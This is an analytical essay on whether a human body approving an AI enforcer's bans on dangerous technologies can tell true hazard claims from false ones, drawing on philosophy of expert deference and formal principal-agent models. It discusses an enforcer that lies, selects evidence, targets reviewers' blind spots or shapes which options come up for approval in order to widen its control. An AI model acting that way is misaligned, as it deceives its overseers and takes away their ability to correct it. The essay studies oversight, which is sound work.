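# Can human bodies judge the danger claims of a far better-informed AI enforcer?

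## The enforcer, the listing body and the rubber-stamp argument

A few technologies might one day let a small group, or even one person, kill millions of people, and no existing authority could reliably stop everyone from building them. Since about 2000, writers on artificial intelligence have considered giving that job to an enforcer, an AI that can block certain activities anywhere in the world and has little or no other authority. In one version of the idea, a human institution called the listing body decides which technologies are dangerous enough to ban, and the AI only enforces the bans.

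However, the listing body has to learn about dangers from someone, and the best-informed party is likely to be the enforcer. A hazard claim is a statement by the enforcer, or any other adviser, that a technology is dangerous enough to list. According to the rubber-stamp argument, people who know far less than the claimant may have no way to judge such a claim, in which case they will approve whatever comes before them and their decision is a formality.

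### Where the idea of a guardian comes from

The general concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify. The machine could be a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", hardly noticeable from day to day, and a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Bostrom worried that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, because nothing exists outside it. When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate and other states can overtake it or intervene.

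In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a reason for wanting such an agency anyway. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and a few people would destroy everything if they could. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

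Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. General protection would require policing good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states. In one vignette, everybody wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond.

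*Creating Friendly AI* (2001), by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already described a guardian with no officers. This was the Sysop, a superintelligent AI that would manage the whole Solar System much as an operating system manages a computer. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty". It would do whatever the inhabitants asked unless the request broke a short set of rules, such as those against killing people or taking more than one's share of resources. Someone who disliked interference might never notice the Sysop until he tried to turn his own property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Yudkowsky preferred a Sysop to many independent superintelligences because he argued that, with enough of them, one would eventually be an aggressor.

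The AI, not humans, would decide whether to have a Sysop, based on its moral starting points and facts that its programmers might not know. In a December 2001 mailing-list post, *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky called the scenario "a *prediction*, not a *decision*" and left the matter to the first friendly superintelligence.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something smaller and temporary in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). His Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots and a mandate to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, it would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would also have a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew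 about them in advance. The Nanny itself would have to predict what the majority would oppose, without a vote, and then hold itself to that prediction. Goertzel openly acknowledged the risk, answering only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw just after launch.

LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises a more basic objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. They may well be right, but the rubber-stamp argument does not depend on their objection. It applies even to an enforcer that blocks everything on its list and nothing else.

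### Why keep the list out of the enforcer's hands

An enforcer that writes its own list of banned technologies can widen its powers. Goertzel's mandate against threatening technologies could cover a rival AI or a better way of switching the Nanny off as easily as a new plague. A separate listing body is supposed to keep the enforcer within the scope people chose for it and to remove mistaken bans from the list.

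Bostrom's argument is narrower than his example of surveillance necklaces suggests, and it fits this arrangement. It supports the power to suppress activities that a very large supermajority very strongly disapproves of, and other powers only insofar as they help with that. Someone then has to establish that this disapproval exists, and asking people is better than having the enforcer guess.

Splitting the powers can also make wrongful bans less likely. Bostrom concedes that global governance creates a single point of failure. With the powers split, a wrongful ban requires both a bad claim from the enforcer and a bad decision by the body. If each goes wrong one time in twenty, and independently, both go wrong together one time in four hundred. The benefit depends entirely on that independence. A body that accepts every claim fails exactly when the enforcer fails, so the rate is one in twenty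 again.

### The argument step by step

1. The enforcer knows far more than the listing body about dangerous technologies, and reasons better about them. (This is epistemic superiority.)
2. The body depends on the enforcer for the evidence on which it decides.
3. A body in that position cannot tell the enforcer's true hazard claims from its false ones.
4. So it would decide the same way whether the claims were true or false.
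5. So its approval adds nothing, and the enforcer in effect writes the list.

The first three steps are empirical. The enforcer's superiority is nearly a stipulation, since nobody would build an enforcer that understood less than the people it protects. The listing body's dependence on the enforcer is a design choice, since the body could have its own laboratories, other AIs or a staff of sceptics. The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that the body cannot tell true from false, and this does not follow from the other two. For example, a copy editor who could never have written a physics textbook can still find the page where two equations are inconsistent.

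The final step also rests on an unstated assumption about values, that a body is useful only for catching false claims. A body might also settle how much risk people will bear, or give a ban legitimacy. In economists' terms, the argument predicts that the body keeps formal authority (the right to decide) while real authority (actual influence over what happens) passes to the enforcer. Some philosophers would not object, because on the view they call preemption, an authority's judgement ought to replace one's own reasons.

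In 2001, Yudkowsky considered a related question about a review board for AI projects. He wrote that the board need not understand the theory better than the best researchers, or even the average ones, and could do some good if it was more competent than at least one leading project. By that test, a listing body facing one vastly superior enforcer is useless. But the test assumes that the reviewer substitutes its overall judgement for the other party's, and a reviewer needs less competence if it only has to find a particular mistake.

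People stay in command of many tools that outperform them. A driver using a navigation app, for example, still chooses where to go. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), a wiki page by Katja Grace and colleagues, sets out the case that humans will lose control to better decision-makers. The key counterargument it lists is that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower anyone, even when the software makes many decisions along the way.

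The comparison is fair up to a point. The driver finds out within the hour whether the route was good, and can try another app tomorrow. A ban on a supposed black ball gives no such feedback. Nothing happens whether the enforcer was right or wrong, except that if it was wrong, the world goes without a useful technology and never learns what it missed.

The same page quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy for the pessimistic side. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews, work trials and references won't tell him which applicant has his interests at heart, because a skilled impostor would pass them all. But Cotra's child has no adult allies. If he had one honest aunt with a business degree, he would be in a much better position, though no cleverer himself. So the analogy supports the argument only if the body depends almost completely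 on the enforcer.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), David Manheim and Aidan Homewood argue that oversight requires understanding a system well enough to detect its failures, and that some automated systems include a human merely "to check a box". Their example of an aid to understanding is a car's speedometer, which gauges speed better than the driver's senses do. A listing body would need something like a speedometer for hazard claims, and it should not have to rely on the enforcer for the readings.

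### What makes a body a rubber stamp

Critics use "rubber stamp" for at least three faults. A body may accept nearly all of an adviser's recommendations (a high agreement rate). It may make no effort to review them, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence. Or it may lack discrimination, meaning that it accepts false claims as often as true ones. The rubber-stamp argument is about lack of discrimination, and the other two faults are poor evidence of it.

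Suppose an enforcer makes 1,000 hazard claims, of which 50 are false. Two bodies review them, and each rejects 30. One picks its 30 at random, while the other rejects only false claims.

| | Rejects 30 at random | Rejects 30 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% |
| False claims caught | 1 or 2 on average | 30 |
| True claims accepted | 97% | 100% |
| False claims accepted | 97% | 40% |
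| Discrimination | 0 points | 60 points |
| Share of the final list that is false | 5% | 2% |

An outsider who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell these bodies apart. The random one has about a one-in-five chance of catching no false claims. It is also worse than having no body, because it rejects 28 or 29 claims about real hazards, one of which could be a black ball. A perfect reviewer would agree with the enforcer only 95 per cent of the time, or every time if the enforcer never erred.

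The table also gives an exact sense to the phrase "adds nothing". Let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *a* the rate at which the body accepts true claims, and *b* the rate at which it accepts false ones. Among the claims it approves, the share that are true is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

When *a* equals *b*, this reduces to *p*, so a claim is as likely to be true after the body approves it as it was on the enforcer's word alone. For the better body, approval raises the probability from 95 to about 98 per cent.

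Effort is just as unreliable a sign that a reviewer can tell true claims from false ones. A committee could spend six months on a dossier that the enforcer wrote and still be unable to tell whether its claims are true. A clerk who runs a computer check on a formal proof could judge it well in a minute, because the proof is a certificate, meaning evidence that a less able party can check for itself.

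### How a claim can mislead

The example leaves out why the 50 claims were false, and the reason matters. The enforcer may have made an honest mistake in its analysis and reported a danger that didn't exist. It may have chosen its evidence selectively, so that each statement was true but the overall impression was false. Or it may have lied, reporting a danger that its own analysis contradicted.

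Repeating a test can expose an honest error, since the enforcer has no interest in hiding it. Fact-checking won't reveal that evidence was selective, so the body needs someone else who knows what is missing. Deception is the hardest case because the enforcer chooses where to lie. The better body in the example missed 20 false claims, and a deceptive enforcer would study those 20. A good score against honest mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how well the body would detect lies.

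An honest enforcer might have to withhold evidence too. Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb could be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, and that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered this in 1933. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation would spread the secret. A government that banned nuclear physics could not explain its reasons in detail either. So for the worst hazards, we should expect honest and dishonest advisers alike to give no explanation. Time may also be short, since Bostrom thinks disaster could follow discovery within hours or days.

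Listing also mixes questions of fact with questions of value. The enforcer's superior knowledge helps in judging how likely a technology is to cause a catastrophe, which is a question of fact. How much risk is acceptable, and what people should give up to reduce it, are questions of value. Goertzel's argument for the Nanny separates the two. It has four empirical premises, including that humans will become less and less able to monitor technology, and one normative premise, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. Bostrom suggests that after the ruin of a few great cities, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, but whether that would be acceptable is a question of value that greater knowledge of physics does not settle.

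So a listing body could leave the facts to the enforcer and keep the value judgments for itself. This division is sensible, but the enforcer could still get a technology banned by overstating its danger. Suppose the body decides to list any technology with more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of devastating civilization within a decade. The true chance for some technology is one in five hundred, but the enforcer reports one in fifty. The body would then apply its standard correctly to the false figure and ban a technology that is actually below its threshold.

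### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 people began to argue publicly about how much to hand over to AI. On 11 November the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described "handoverism", a view common in San Francisco that humanity will survive but entrust its direction to an AI. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that after superintelligence "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go". He added that it was still much better than everyone dying. Teslo asked what democracy would mean in such a world, and where most of humanity would get to consent to it.

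Teslo also quoted the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that its aims were good. Teslo doubted that anyone could determine that. This doubt applies the rubber-stamp argument to handing control to an AI. If people cannot judge a superior mind's claims about dangerous technology, it is hard to see how they could judge its claims about itself.

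Two weeks later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), by Madison Mills of Axios, reported a common view inside the AI company Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to "surrender human free will", and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reported that his reply rested on a distinction between governance and tasks. Amodei opposes handing governance to AI, but thinks more autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases for tasks such as driving a car or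 designing a cancer drug. An enforcer under a listing body is hard to place in this distinction, because policing the world's laboratories is both a task and a large part of governing.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), which also noted that Amodei's reply did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reported that Amodei accused rival chief executives of trading in slogans and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. Because all four men run competing AI businesses, there is reason to discount their tone, but not to dismiss Altman's and Wang's warnings about losing control.

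The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Axios framing uncharitable, since people already leave some decisions to AI when they have it write code, and found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. But *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also criticizes the other camp, arguing that most AI companies know people do not want a handover and have nothing better to offer. Mowshowitz considers the alternatives either worse or too unstable to last, and knows of only one exception, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. An AI enforcer under a human listing body is one of these alternatives. The AI does the policing and humans keep the decision, so the arrangement differs from a handover only to the extent that the people on the body can tell a true hazard claim from a false one.

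## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a better-informed adviser

Philosophers were arguing about patients who cannot check a cardiologist's reasoning, and jurors who cannot rerun a chemist's tests, long before anyone proposed an AI enforcer. Some think such people should simply believe the expert. If they are right, a listing body that accepts every hazard claim from a well-informed enforcer may be acting as it should.

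### The case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it, even if she could never follow the expert's evidence herself. She may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are sound. Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". Scientists also defer to each other. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team reached a given number.

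Hardwig thought, however, that a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or covering up a mistake. He thought such charges matter less among peers, who can expose a dishonest colleague by testing his arguments. A listing body can't count on being able to expose the enforcer this way. Its reason to defer therefore depends on already knowing that the enforcer is honest, which is a large part of what it needs to find out.

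The legal philosopher Joseph Raz started from orders instead of beliefs. In *The Problem of Authority*, he considered what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, which dates from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that someone normally has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. Their directive then preempts your own judgement instead of being weighed against it.

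Zagzebski (2014) defends the same thesis for beliefs in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. She argues that if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out yourself, the authority's belief should replace your other reasons. If the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe that instead. According to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

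A body that followed this advice would list whatever the enforcer called dangerous, whether or not the claim was true, so it would fit the definition of a rubber stamp. Zagzebski's view therefore doesn't refute the rubber-stamp argument. Someone who holds her view can agree that the body doesn't discriminate between true and false claims, and reply that a body with worse judgement than its adviser shouldn't try to.

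### Why adding a weaker judgement can make the result worse

Raz argues for preemption using the example of an investor who must decide whether to sell some shares. All he knows about his financial adviser is that she is right more often than he is. If he gives her opinion extra weight but sometimes overrules her, he will match her error rate when he follows her and have his own higher error rate when he overrules her.

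The same thing happens with hazard claims. Suppose that the enforcer classifies 95 per cent of technologies correctly, that the body working alone would manage 70 per cent, and that their errors are independent. For 1,000 technologies, the results would be:

| | Body right | Body wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer right | 665 | 285 |
| Enforcer wrong | 35 | 15 |

The body and the enforcer disagree about 320 technologies, and the enforcer is right about 285 of those. If the body overrules it in a share *q* of the disagreements, without knowing which ones to pick, the final accuracy is 0.95 − 0.25*q*. Accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent if the body overrules the enforcer in half of the disagreements, and it matches the enforcer's own 95 per cent only if the body never overrules it.

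Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects guess whether the next light will be green or red. If green comes up 75 per cent of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green about 75 per cent of the time, which makes them right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

But Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, points out that following an authority except when you know it is wrong is better than always following it. If the body could recognise for certain 10 of the 35 cases in which it is right and the enforcer wrong, and deferred in all the others, it would be right in 96 per cent of cases, more than the enforcer. Raz assumed that the investor had no other relevant information, so his argument works against a body that overrules the enforcer on a general hunch, but not against one that has found an arithmetical error.

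In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but thinks this argument for it fails, because a believer can suspend judgement. If the body formed no belief in the 320 disputed cases, it would hold 15 false beliefs instead of the enforcer's 50. But a listing body is more like the investor, because while it suspends judgement the technology stays legal, just as if it had rejected the claim, unless it can impose a temporary ban.

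Keren also notes that Raz's argument works if both kinds of mistake are about equally bad. Here they aren't, since a missed black ball could end a civilization and a mistaken ban loses one technology. This difference makes it harder for the body to disagree with the enforcer. Suppose the body wants to list anything with more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a true hazard, and that hazardous and safe technologies are equally common. When the enforcer reports a hazard and the body thinks otherwise, the chance of a hazard is still 89 per cent. A decisive test might bring it below 1 per cent, but a vague doubt would not, because the body would need further evidence that is more than 800 times as likely to turn up if the technology is safe as if it is hazardous.

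An enforcer that judges danger better than the listing body is also not necessarily reliable. Keren imagines an ignorant student who defers to a slightly less ignorant one, and denies that this justifies the first student's belief. An enforcer could forecast the effects of unbuilt technologies far better than any human and still be wrong most of the time.

### An adviser's word as one piece of evidence

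Lackey rejects preemption altogether. Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, and says the patient may then stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey asks how the patient could notice the mistake. The order seems absurd only because of what else she knows about pills, which she is supposed to have set aside. A person who stops collecting evidence because she trusts an authority will also have nothing else to rely on if the authority turns out to be a fraud.

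Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with the other evidence, as jurors do. She remarks that jurors would in many ways be superfluous if experts had preemptive authority. She also thinks an adviser should be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks the specialist shouldn't assert it because she couldn't respond to a single challenge.

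Lackey suggests that laypeople who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell who explains clearly and listens with an open mind. This is a good standard for the enforcer's hazard claims, but it is less useful for detecting lies, because a sufficiently capable enforcer could do both while misleading them.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), the philosopher Christoph Jäger called preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and contrasted it with "Socratic" authority, which helps people to understand a subject for themselves. But in *Epistemic Authority* (2022), he concedes that a layperson may not benefit if the gap in knowledge is too great. He also reports three checks from the philosopher Thomas Grundmann that require no expertise in the subject: whether other authorities disagree, whether the argument contains a logical mistake, and whether the claim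 implies something false in another field. A listing body could use the last two even if no other authority knew as much as the enforcer.

*Epistemic Authority*, a conference paper by Constantin and Grundmann, takes a position in between. It argues that a layperson should stop relying directly on her own evidence because the authority has probably evaluated that evidence better. This seems right when the authority has seen the evidence. But if a laboratory technician on the listing body knows that a particular instrument gives false readings, and the enforcer doesn't, the argument gives her no reason to keep quiet.

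### Applying preemption to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems that reliably outperform their users. What he calls "AI preemptionism" extends Zagzebski's thesis to the output of such systems. He sees its appeal, since some narrow systems make fewer errors than human experts and never get tired, but he thinks three standard objections are stronger in the case of AI.

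One objection to preemption is that even a good authority may overlook something the layperson knows. An AI's impressive statistics can make it seem infallible, so users assume it has already taken their reasons into account. Another objection, which Lange takes from Lackey, is that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community. An AI can shape what its users see without their noticing, and Lange thinks it shows fewer signs of failure, such as hesitation or incoherence, than a human does. Finally, a person who preempts gives up her own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without an explanation no longer has any medical basis for it. Lange's complaints about missing hesitation and missing reasons are somewhat out of date, because current models express doubt and will explain almost anything on request, though their explanations may not be accurate.

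Lange recommends a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the user defers by default but holds back in any of these situations:

- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

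He thinks few current systems deserve even this conditional deference, though some medical-imaging tools come close. The rule is more like Lackey's policy of following an authority with exceptions than weighing everything anew each time.

Nobody can validate an AI enforcer on technologies that destroy civilizations, because no such destruction has happened. Under Lange's first condition, the body should therefore not defer to the enforcer on the most important hazard claims. But that doesn't tell the body what to believe instead, and there may be no comparably reliable adviser to ask.

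### Five ways to judge an expert

Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. The listing body is in a worse position because it may have only one adviser, with no peer, and that adviser also enforces the list.

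Goldman doubts that novices can assess most expert arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the premises are true. But a novice watching two experts debate may notice that one answers every point and the other doesn't. A human critic could debate the enforcer, but a much cleverer enforcer would probably win whether or not its claim was true. The enforcer's stated reasoning is not a reliable substitute for a debate. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the reasoning that AI models display does not always reflect how they reached their answers, and evidence that even a random explanation can increase trust. The body can still use any parts of an argument that it can check itself, such as a calculation.

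Agreement among experts is worth something only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. Let *H* be the hazard claim, *E* the enforcer's assertion of it and *A* a second adviser's agreement. Together, *E* and *A* multiply the odds on *H* by

[P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)] × [P(*A* | *E*, *H*) / P(*A* | *E*, not *H*)].

If the second adviser agrees as readily when the claim is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such an adviser a "non-discriminating reflector", like a guru's devoted follower. Agreement from copies of the enforcer, even a thousand of them, would also add no evidence.

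The formula does not require the second adviser to be a peer, though. If a much weaker AI agreed with 90 per cent of the enforcer's true claims and 45 per cent of its false ones, its agreement would double the odds that a claim was true. But there must still be someone independent to consult, and enforcement puts that at risk. Once a technology is on the list, research on it may be illegal, and the enforcer would shut down the laboratories that could have found it harmless.

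Goldman thinks that appraisals and credentials ultimately rest on agreement too, since examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners believe. Human examiners could certify an enforcer on questions they can check, but its hardest hazard claims are, almost by definition, ones they can't. If the enforcer can stop its examiners' work, they also have a reason to assess it leniently.

A novice can find evidence that an expert is biased without consulting a second expert. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The enforcer also has a conflict of interest, because every listing extends what it controls. A novice with two experts can turn to the unbiased one, but a body with one adviser can only discount what it hears, and discounting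 every claim by the same amount doesn't show which ones are false.

Goldman suggests that a novice's best evidence may be an adviser's track record. Most people can't predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see on the day whether it happens. This test works even when there is only one adviser. It works badly when the adviser is also an enforcer, because if the enforcer prevents every danger it predicts, no one can see whether the danger would have occurred. The body judging its claims would have to rely on smaller predictions that can be checked, such as the results of contained experiments, which people have tried using to score advisers. It would then have to hope that the enforcer is equally honest about the large ones.

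### Being right and being in charge

These arguments are mostly about what to believe, but listing a technology is an action that gives people a new duty. Keren illustrates the difference with a law telling everyone to drive on the left, which creates a duty that did not exist before. An expert's assertion creates no reasons of that kind, and if she had no good reason for it, she gives her audience none.

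David Estlund, a political philosopher, relies on a similar distinction in *Democratic Authority* (2008). To someone who claims a right to rule because he knows better, Estlund would reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people may dispute who the experts are or suspect them of hidden biases. Raz is closer to the opposite view, since he thinks better guidance normally brings authority, but he makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.

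If Estlund is right, the enforcer's knowledge gives it no right to write the list. That protects the body's formal authority, but the rubber-stamp argument is compatible with the body having that authority, and having it doesn't help the body tell true danger claims from false ones. Formal authority isn't enough for Estlund either, since he defends democracy partly on the ground that it makes better decisions than a random procedure would. A body that can't tell true danger claims from false ones doesn't make decisions better in this way.

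The body is better placed to judge questions of value. Suppose an honest enforcer reports that a new way of editing microbes has a one-in-300 chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade and would probably cure several common diseases. The body can't improve on those figures, but it can decide that the cures are worth the risk, and it might ban the same technique if the chance were one in 30. These decisions depend on what people care about as well as on the enforcer's report, so the body has real authority over the list as long as the enforcer reports honestly.

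### Whether "dangerous" is a fact

This defence depends on the enforcer being able to report facts without making value judgements, which is difficult with a word like "dangerous". Someone who calls a technology dangerous is predicting what it might do and also judging that the risk is too high. Hardwig's list of things he believed on other people's authority included the claim that nuclear power plants are "not safe (enough)". An engineer knows more than Hardwig about how often reactors fail, but not about how safe they should be.

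In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner took the objection further, arguing that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. By this argument, an enforcer that reports only "dangerous" or "not dangerous" has already chosen how much risk people should bear. Judges who review expert agencies face a similar problem and have disagreed over whether to examine the science at all.

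Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists should give probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. A listing body could apply this by refusing any hazard claim that came without a probability. This would help a good deal, because the body would then set its own threshold for acting.

The figures would still depend on some value judgments, however. Someone has to decide whether "catastrophe" covers only deaths or also the loss of political freedom. The chance that a technology will kill millions also depends on how strictly governments police it, which depends on how much intrusion people will tolerate. The body could ask the enforcer to recalculate under different definitions and policies and see whether the answer changes. That takes little expertise, but the body would have to know which assumptions to question, and the enforcer may have made thousands.

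## Formal models of an uninformed decider and an informed adviser

The sociologist Max Weber described something like the listing body's position a century ago. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021), he wrote that a political master faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an "expert". He thought this held for a king, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums. When Frederick the Great decreed the abolition of serfdom, his officials treated the decrees as an amateur's passing ideas and ignored them. Weber also noticed that officials protect their advantage by keeping secrets, and that rulers defend themselves by using one expert to check another.

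Economists have since built mathematical models of this relationship. In several of them, an uninformed decider is right to approve whatever the adviser proposes. But the amount of control the decider loses varies considerably between models, depending mainly on what sort of evidence the adviser has to produce.

### Who decides when only one side knows the facts

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a principal, such as a company's board, and an agent, such as its manager. The two can carry out one of several projects, or none, and at first neither can tell the projects apart. Each then investigates. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Raising either probability takes effort. Some projects are very bad, so someone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than choose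 at random. The agent then makes a recommendation, and the principal, who has formal authority, decides.

If the principal has learned the facts, she picks her own favourite project and the recommendation doesn't matter. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. If neither has, nothing happens. With a listing body that learns the facts 5 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.05) and an enforcer that learns them 95 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.95), the model gives these results:

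| Who knows the facts | Probability | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| The body, with or without the enforcer | 0.05 | The body |
| Only the enforcer | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | The enforcer |
| Neither | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | Nobody |

The body or the enforcer makes a decision in 95.25 per cent of cases, and the enforcer makes about 95 per cent of those decisions (0.9025 / 0.9525). The body therefore has only about a twentieth of the real authority, although it has all the formal authority.

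The principal accepts because refusing would cost her more. Let *B* be the value to her of her own favourite project, and α*B* the average value to her of the agent's favourite, where α measures how close their interests are. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

If α is 0.8, this comes to 0.77*B*. If she refused everything she couldn't verify, she would get 0.05*B*.

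The model also explains why a better adviser can lead a principal to put less effort into learning the facts herself. Each unit increase in her probability of learning them adds (1 − α*e*)*B* to her expected benefit. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6*B* when the agent has an informed proposal half the time (*e* = 0.5), but only 0.24*B* when *e* is 0.95. A body facing an excellent enforcer would therefore have good reason to spend less on its own laboratories, which would make it more dependent on the enforcer. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a formal theory of advice to political leaders, also describes tensions between an adviser's competence and the expected quality of its advice.

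The agent may prefer an ignorant principal. Aghion and Tirole show that he gains from helping her investigate only if β is greater than *e*, where β is the value to him of her favourite project as a share of the value of his own favourite. Our enforcer would gain from helping the body investigate only if the body's choice were worth over 95 per cent as much to it as its own. An enforcer that cared about getting its way would have the same reason for secrecy as Weber's officials.

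Urgency makes matters worse, because a principal with less time investigates less thoroughly. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an agent whose project is bad for the principal might delay proposing it for this reason, in which case a late proposal deserves extra attention. They don't formalize this, but it seems a sensible rule for a body that receives a hazard claim an hour before the supposed disaster.

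They also warn against measuring real authority by how often the principal overrules the agent, because an agent won't propose what he expects the principal to reject. An enforcer that knew the body's standards could reach 100 per cent agreement by submitting only claims that met them, and the high rate would then be a sign of the body's influence.

Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is never harmful to the principal on average. That is doubtful for hazard claims, because a false claim leads to a ban that only does harm. In a footnote, they consider a case in which one of the relevant projects would lose the principal money. If the agent can prove what he knows, a veto can be useful even to an ignorant principal, who can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the harmful project.

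A listing decision is also simpler than choosing among projects, since the body can only say yes or no. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, analysed this case with an adviser who is biased towards yes. Suppose the principal has no information of her own and would say no without advice. If the bias is small, she follows every recommendation, and the outcome is the same as if she had let the adviser decide. If the bias is large, she rejects everything. In either case, she cannot distinguish one claim from another, so her authority protects her only when the adviser is so biased that she does better to ignore the advice.

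The result changes if the decider has some independent information. She then follows the adviser when her own evidence is middling and ignores him when it is strong, and she does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it. However, Garfagnini and colleagues assume for this result that her evidence is as good as the adviser's. A listing body's evidence would be much weaker than the enforcer's, and would seldom be strong enough to justify overruling it.

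Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, apply the distinction between formal and real authority to research teams that include AI. In their view, human approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. They point out that whoever controls which options come up for approval can shape the decision without any right to approve. The enforcer would have this power even over a very good listing body, because the body can reject a false hazard claim but can't easily correct the enforcer's failure to mention a technology that should have been on the list.

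### Talk, facts and chosen tests

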